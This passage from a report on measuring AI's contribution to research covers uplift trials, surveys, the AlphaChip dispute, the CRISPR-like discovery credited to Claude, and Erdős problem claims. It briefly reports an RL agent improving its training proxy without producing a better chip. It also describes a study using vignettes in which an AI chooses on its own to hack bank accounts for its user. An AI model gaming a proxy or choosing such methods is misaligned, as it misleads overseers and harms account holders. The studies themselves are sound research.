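assuming that the researcher has to do every failed task from the beginning. For three-hour tasks and a success rate of 46%, this is 1.38 hours minus $c$. If $c$ is half an hour, 100 tasks take 212 hours instead of 300. If $c$ is an hour and a half, they take 312 hours, and the researchers would have done better without the agent. The same 46% is compatible with both.

The formula can also understate the benefit, because a failed attempt may leave something useful and people can help an agent that gets stuck. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and unaided success rates leave those tasks out. A poor unaided result therefore doesn't show that a model is useless to a person. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real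 work?*, found that none of six models met the standard the research group Epoch AI expects of an employee on its own work tasks, but an employee working with one of them might still get more done.

The rise from 23% to 46% is also hard to interpret. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they learned what agents are good at, the success rate would rise even with the same agents.

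### An older model as the control

Most people will no longer agree to work without AI, but they may agree to work with an older model. METR tried this in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026). It randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

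Everyone had the same task, so nobody could hold back the tedious ones. Counting only active human time also settles how to treat the minutes when an agent works alone, although it ignores the cost of computing. But the 1.8 is the gain from one model to the next, so it would be the same whether Opus 4.6 had doubled people's speed or slowed them down. The pilot also covered only one task, and the speed-up may not carry over to others.

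A trial can also set a fixed task and compare people who use AI with a group that works without it. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier trials of this kind, which found speed-ups of 56% and 21%, but object that such tasks are often artificial. In the trial with the larger effect, developers wrote a basic web server, a kind of program that probably appears many times in models' training data.

METR has considered assigning each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI, so that nobody could sort their tasks between the two conditions. This would put off even more AI enthusiasts, because those assigned to work without AI would have to give it up for every task. It would also need more participants for the same precision. Shorter trials with higher pay might bring some of the enthusiasts back.

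### Firms that adopted later

Researchers can avoid asking anyone to give up AI by comparing firms that adopted it at different times. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They measured how each firm's output changed after it adopted AI, and subtracted the change over the same months in firms that hadn't yet adopted it. Agents increased lines of code by 30% and code submissions by 23%. The increase in finished pieces of work was small and not statistically significant, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The extra code piled up at the review stage, where checks took longer and more submissions needed revision.

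This design covers real work on a scale that would be too expensive for any trial, and it includes the enthusiasts. It assumes that early and late adopters would have followed similar paths without AI. If firms tend to buy agents just before they expand, the method will attribute the expansion to the agents. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depends largely on how long security and legal approval take, which has little to do with a firm's growth. That is plausible, but it protects against bias less well than random assignment. Their estimates also include employees at adopting firms who hardly used AI, so they don't show what a heavy user gains.

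### Asking people what they would have done

A survey is much cheaper than a trial and can be run even where nobody will give up AI. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median answers about the value of the work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. For example, a researcher might get an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may not matter much.

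The survey's weakness is that respondents have to estimate the counterfactual themselves, and the developers in the 2025 trial got it wrong by about 40 percentage points. METR's own employees, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed, on two or more questions, that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR could look at public output from two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents may not be typical.

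Surveys have also asked what people would give up to keep AI, which sounds more concrete, but nobody had to give anything up. The median OpenAI researcher said they would sacrifice 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep coding agents, and METR's median respondent said they would pay 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR suggests actually removing access for a month with some probability, so that the answers have consequences. Choosing at random who loses access would also create a small control group.

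Even an accurate figure for one kind of work needs converting into a figure for the whole job. METR (2026) does this for researchers with the formula

$$U = \left[\beta\, g^{\,\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)},$$

where $U$ is the researcher's overall gain, $\beta$ is the share of time that went on coding before AI, $g$ is how many times faster coding has become, and $\sigma$ measures how easily extra code can make up for less of everything else. Take a researcher who used to spend half the time coding and now codes four times as fast. If extra code can't replace any other work ($\sigma = 0$), the overall gain is 1.6 times. If it replaces other work fairly easily ($\sigma = 2$), the gain is 2.5 times. METR doesn't know the right value of $\sigma$ for AI research, so it calculates the gain for a range of values.

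Records of people's sessions with AI agents show what the agent did without relying on anyone's memory. METR has analysed 5,305 of these records from its own technical staff to look for an upper limit on the gain from using agents. However, the records don't show which of the agent's tasks anyone would have done without it.

### Comparisons with the past

The past cost of human work can also serve as a baseline. METR (2026) looked at a public contest to shorten the training time of NanoGPT, a small language model. Using interviews with two contributors and estimates from a language model, it put the cost of each 1% improvement at roughly $2,500 of human labour. It then had agents work on the same problem and looked for the budget at which people become better value than the agent. After spending more than $10,000 on agents, it put this budget at between zero and $3,000, depending on the model.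 When METR tested the agents' improvements again, those from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 remained, but the apparent improvements from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared.

This measures people and agents on the same scale, but there is very little data on people. It also compares people alone with agents alone, although most researchers now work with agents. METR says an experiment comparing people with and without AI would be better but is hard to organise.

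A broader version compares the recent pace of progress with its earlier trend. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR collected the histories of seven efforts to make algorithms more efficient. None showed a clear acceleration like those it found in mathematics and in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, although two of the seven records included contributions from AI. A steady trend doesn't prove that AI added nothing, because progress might have slowed without it as the easy improvements ran out. An acceleration may also have causes other than AI. At OpenAI, experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but eWeek points out that the available computing power had grown substantially too.

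Outsiders given access inside a company could in principle judge all of this evidence together, as METR did at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to combine it.

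## Case reports: disputed credit in chip design, biology and mathematics

A scientific discovery usually happens only once, so nobody can randomly assign it to people with and without AI. When a company credits a result to an AI system, outsiders have to infer what would have happened without it from dates, records and whatever they can rerun. Chip design is best suited to this because researchers can run several methods on the same chip and compare the layouts.

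### Google's chip-placement agent

A computer chip contains large components called macros, such as memory arrays, and up to millions of much smaller standard cells. The positions of the macros affect how much wire the chip needs, how much power it uses and how fast it runs. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that an agent trained by reinforcement learning could lay out a chip block in under six hours. They said its layouts matched or beat those of human experts on every key measure. Google later named the method AlphaChip.

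The agent places the macros one at a time on a grid, and another program then places the standard cells in clusters. Routing all the wires takes too long to do after every attempt, so the agent learns from a proxy cost that is quicker to calculate:

$$\text{proxy cost} = \text{wire length} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{density} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{congestion}.$$

*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Google's earlier preprint, used three reference policies. One was a team of human designers, who refined their layouts over several weeks with feedback from commercial software. Another was RePlAce, an academic placement program. The third was simulated annealing, an optimisation method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it, along with some that make it worse, especially early on.

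Critics suggested that AlphaChip had looked good because Google's versions of the older methods were weak. They also suspected that commercial design software had done part of the agent's work. Before the agent starts, a program groups the standard cells into clusters, and Google guided this step with rough cell positions from the commercial software.

### Taking away the initial placement

In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tested whether the agent benefited from a commercial tool's cell positions. For comparison, they piled all the cells on a single point before the clustering step, so that the positions carried no information. On the one chip they tested this way, the agent's layouts needed up to 10% less wire when it had the commercial tool's positions.

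In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied that piling up the cells had produced badly formed clusters, which would harm the result whether or not the original positions contained useful information. They ran their own version without the positions and set the clustering software to make groups of similar size. On a block from one of Google's AI chips, the wire length was 5,133 without the positions and 5,176 with them.

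The San Diego team later repeated its test in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. With a newer version of Google's code and longer training, the initial positions no longer helped, and the layout made without them needed 5% less wire. Each side's latest test covers only one design, but both suggest that the commercial tool's initial positions don't explain AlphaChip's results.

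### Pre-training and computing power

Goldie and colleagues objected more broadly that the critics had tested a weakened version of the method. In the *Nature* paper, the agent was pre-trained on 20 other blocks for 48 hours before it worked on the test blocks, whereas the critics' agent had no pre-training. In one of Google's experiments, an agent without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the result that a pre-trained agent reached in six. The critics had also used 26 processes instead of 512 to collect experience and 8 graphics processors instead of 16, stopped training too early, and chosen chips built with older manufacturing technology.

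The updated study changed the experiment to address these objections. It started from the pre-trained agent that Google released in August 2024, used 256 collecting processes, trained for twice as long as recommended and added designs for a modern 7-nanometre process. It kept 8 graphics processors, citing a later paper in which Google researchers recommended that set-up. Cheng and colleagues also strengthened annealing by running 80 searches at once and periodically replacing the worst with copies of the best.

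Google has published one of its own 7-nanometre test cases, so it is possible to check whether the critics trained the agent properly. Their pre-trained agent reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 in Google's published run, so poor training probably doesn't explain its results. Annealing reached 0.750, a lead small enough to be due to chance, but the annealed layout also needed an estimated 14% less wire.

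The gaps were larger on BlackParrot, an open-source processor, in a 7-nanometre version. The timing shortfall adds up how late signals arrive, and the last column counts one graphics processor as ten ordinary ones:

| Method | Wire length (metres) | Timing shortfall (nanoseconds) | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 8.88 | 1,449 | about 19,600 |
| Simulated annealing | 7.27 | 425 | about 780 |
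| RePlAce | 6.72 | 590 | 0.2 |
| Commercial tool | 6.10 | 240 | about 5 |
| Human experts | 6.52 | 357 | – |

AlphaChip did better in some other tests. Across three designs and three manufacturing processes, it had a smaller timing shortfall than annealing in six of nine cases. But annealing used less wire in seven cases and had a lower proxy cost in six. The commercial tool used the least wire in eight of the nine.

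Part of the problem may be that proxy cost is a poor measure of chip quality. On BlackParrot, the human layout had a much worse proxy cost than AlphaChip's (1.186 against 0.908) but needed 27% less wire. An agent can therefore improve the proxy cost it was trained on without producing a better chip.

### Where the chip dispute stands

Goldie and colleagues consider the comparison with commercial software unfair because the version in the 2023 study came out years after their method and might have built on it. To measure what AlphaChip added in 2021, an evaluator should indeed compare it with the tools of that time. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran a 2019 version of the commercial tool on one 7-nanometre design. Its layout used 13% less wire than the pre-trained AlphaChip's but had slightly worse timing.

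Google's strongest evidence is a blind comparison from May 2020. Engineers ranked layouts of 20 Google blocks without knowing which method had produced them, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4, with three ties, and another by 15 to 1, with four ties. Google has since used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its AI chips. This is good evidence that AlphaChip improved on what Google's engineers would otherwise have used for those blocks. Outsiders can't check the comparison, because the blocks are secret and the vendors' licences forbid publishing such results. As Goldie and colleagues describe it, the study also didn't include annealing.

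Both sets of results could be correct if AlphaChip works best on blocks like those it was trained on. To find out, researchers would have to run every method on both Google's blocks and the public ones, with equal computing power, and compare the chips after routing. Madden, a critic quoted in Communications of the ACM, points out that Google could run the public benchmarks itself.

*Nature* investigated the complaints and let the paper stand, with an addendum in September 2024. The critic Igor Markov still maintained that none of the major concerns had been addressed, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*. His *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* had made the case against the method. Goldie and colleagues object that Markov co-authored one of the two studies his analysis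 rests on, and that he works for a company that sells competing tools. Neither point affects the San Diego measurements. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful independent reproduction of the *Nature* results. The evidence favours the older methods on public designs, but the question is still open for Google's own designs.

### The CRISPR-like system

Bacteria use CRISPR systems to defend themselves against viruses, and biologists use enzymes from these systems to edit genes. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. If every agent ran the whole time, the search would have taken a single agent more than two years.

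The CNN journalist Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had played a larger role in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested.

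The dates and DNA sequences in the Copenhagen team's drafts, laboratory records and conversations with Claude could show whether the team found the system first. If it did, the finding would probably have become public without Anthropic. This would be a case of preemption, in which the agents' contribution to biology was to bring the announcement forward. Their rediscovery would still be good evidence of what they can do, unless information from Copenhagen had reached them.

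Anthropic responded that Claude isn't trained on users' transcripts and that the company's biology team can't read them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026). If so, that rules out the two most obvious routes for a leak. A stronger test would repeat the search with a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team's conversations took place, though even a perfect result wouldn't show who was first.

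It also wouldn't show how far people steered the search. Anthropic's researchers presumably chose the databases and wrote the instructions, and a narrow enough instruction can contain most of a discovery. Researchers could measure this by running new groups of agents with instructions of varying detail. Most of the credit for the search belongs to the agents if they often find the system after a broad request to look for unusual enzymes, but much of it belongs to the hint if they find the system only when told what kind of pattern to look for and where. Giving the same hint to a conventional search program would then show what the agents added.

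Credit also depends on what the agents first produced. If they flagged thousands of patterns and a biologist picked out this one, the biologist's judgement was part of the discovery. As of early October, nobody knew what the system did, so nobody had yet earned credit for working out its function.

### Old papers presented as new solutions

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced on social media that the company's model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Weil deleted the post after Bloom replied that the model had found existing papers that solved them. The website had listed the problems as "open" only because Bloom didn't know of a solution.

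Checking the publication dates settled this dispute. All the proofs existed before GPT-5 began its search, so it added no new ones. It did help correct the website, since Bloom's list would otherwise have kept describing solved problems as open. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the work by saying that searching the mathematical literature is hard and that the model had made it much faster. That is a fair claim about a search tool, but the original announcement was wrong because it used Bloom's list as the baseline for what mathematicians knew.

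### A conjecture open since 1946

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if there are $n$ points in a plane. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give $n - 1$ such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives almost $2n$. A more carefully scaled grid does slightly better, with a number of pairs that grows a little faster than $n$. Erdős conjectured that nothing could do much better than that. More precisely, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, the largest possible number of pairs should be below

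$$n^{1+\varepsilon}$$

once $n$ is large enough.

An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 by showing that, for some fixed $\varepsilon$, there are arbitrarily large sets of points with more than $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ pairs. The Decoder reported that month, in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Their check established that the proof is correct, but not that it is new. However, this was one of the best-known problems in its field, so an earlier solution is much less likely to have gone unnoticed than a solution to an obscure problem on Bloom's list.

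The long wait is also evidence about what people would have done without the model. If mathematicians had the same small chance of settling the question in each of the 80 years from 1946, their failure every year puts the 95% upper limit on that chance at about 3/80, or just under 4% a year. So they probably wouldn't have settled it in 2026. But a chance of 4% a year adds up to more than 50% over 20 years, so we can't conclude from the record that the model saved mathematicians a generation of work.

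The assumption of a constant chance could be wrong in either direction. New techniques may have made the answer easier to find shortly before the model found it. Companies also try their models on many open problems and announce the ones the models solve, which may be the ones that people were about to solve. But if most specialists believed the conjecture, few of them would have spent years looking for a counterexample, and that might not have changed without the model.

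A problem's age is weaker evidence when few people have tried to solve it. The ten problems in Weil's post had also long been listed as open, although somebody had already solved them. A prize is a better sign of sustained effort. *The Fight Over OpenAI's Math Breakthrough* (Wright, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations for fluid motion. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a solution since 2000, so mathematicians had good reasons to try.

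Nobody can now test how long people would have taken to settle the unit distance conjecture, because any mathematician who tried would already know it is false. Measuring how much people helped the model would be easier. OpenAI could rerun the model with only the problem statement, after removing the proof and all discussion of it from the training data, and count how often it succeeds.

### Tracing who shaped the goals

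When nobody can rerun the work, researchers can instead study the record of how people and AI produced it. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) presents CoTrace, a method for doing this with conversations between people and language models. CoTrace breaks each goal into small requirements that can be checked separately, such as a rest stop after lunch in a plan for a day in New York. A language model then identifies who introduced or changed each requirement, and which earlier remarks may have prompted it. CoTrace adds up these influences to calculate each participant's share.

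In 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning, the AI models supplied 11–26% of the goal-shaping and did 96–99% of the work of carrying out the goals. They influenced detailed requirements more than overall aims. They also influenced people indirectly. Of 30 sampled requirements that users had introduced, 60% were responses to something the model had produced, such as a draft that made the user notice what was missing.

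These shares describe who said what, and don't measure what would have happened otherwise. If the model suggests the rest stop, it gets the same credit whether the traveller was about to ask for one or would never have thought of it. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to repeat the conversation without the suggestion, with a traveller who hadn't already heard it. Kim and colleagues ran simulations that changed how the model worked with a user, but those compare one way of using AI with another.

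In a separate study, ten people saw CoTrace's analysis of their own conversations, and their estimates of who had contributed what moved by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that people misjudge their own contributions. The shift shows that the analysis is persuasive, but without an independent measure of contribution, we can't tell whether the new estimates are more accurate.

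Even a complete trace wouldn't settle who should get the credit. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) describes a scientist who uses AI to review a paper. The AI may have written an objection that the scientist has checked and can defend, or one that the scientist doesn't understand. The record of who wrote the words could be identical in both cases. Ye argues that accountability should depend on whether somebody understands the judgement and will answer for it.

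### How people assign causes

Judges, managers and newspaper readers mostly rely on intuition to decide whether a person or an AI caused something. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied these intuitions with stories in which an AI hacks bank accounts and people lose money. Participants rated how far the AI and its user had each caused the loss, on a scale from 0 to 100:

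| Version of the story | AI | User |
|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| User tells the AI to make money, and the AI chooses hacking | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 78.1 | 48.0 |

In Carro and Lagnado's study, participants saw an AI that carried out the hacking as the main cause only when it had chosen the method. When the AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking, participants rated the human as more of a cause than an AI in the same role. In another version, the AI consisted of a language model and an agentic tool, and participants saw the tool as more of a cause than the model.

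Carro and Lagnado also asked participants how likely the loss would have been without each party. In the version where the user ordered the hacking, the answers for the AI and the user didn't differ significantly, yet participants judged the user to be much more of a cause than the AI. They evidently considered something besides the counterfactual, perhaps who had been free to act differently.

The counterfactual answers are only guesses about an invented event. No fact could establish whether the hacking would have been 20% or 40% likely without the AI, because the story doesn't include that probability. The experiments measure what people believe about causes, which matters for predicting how a jury will react, but a company can't use them to find out what its agent contributed.
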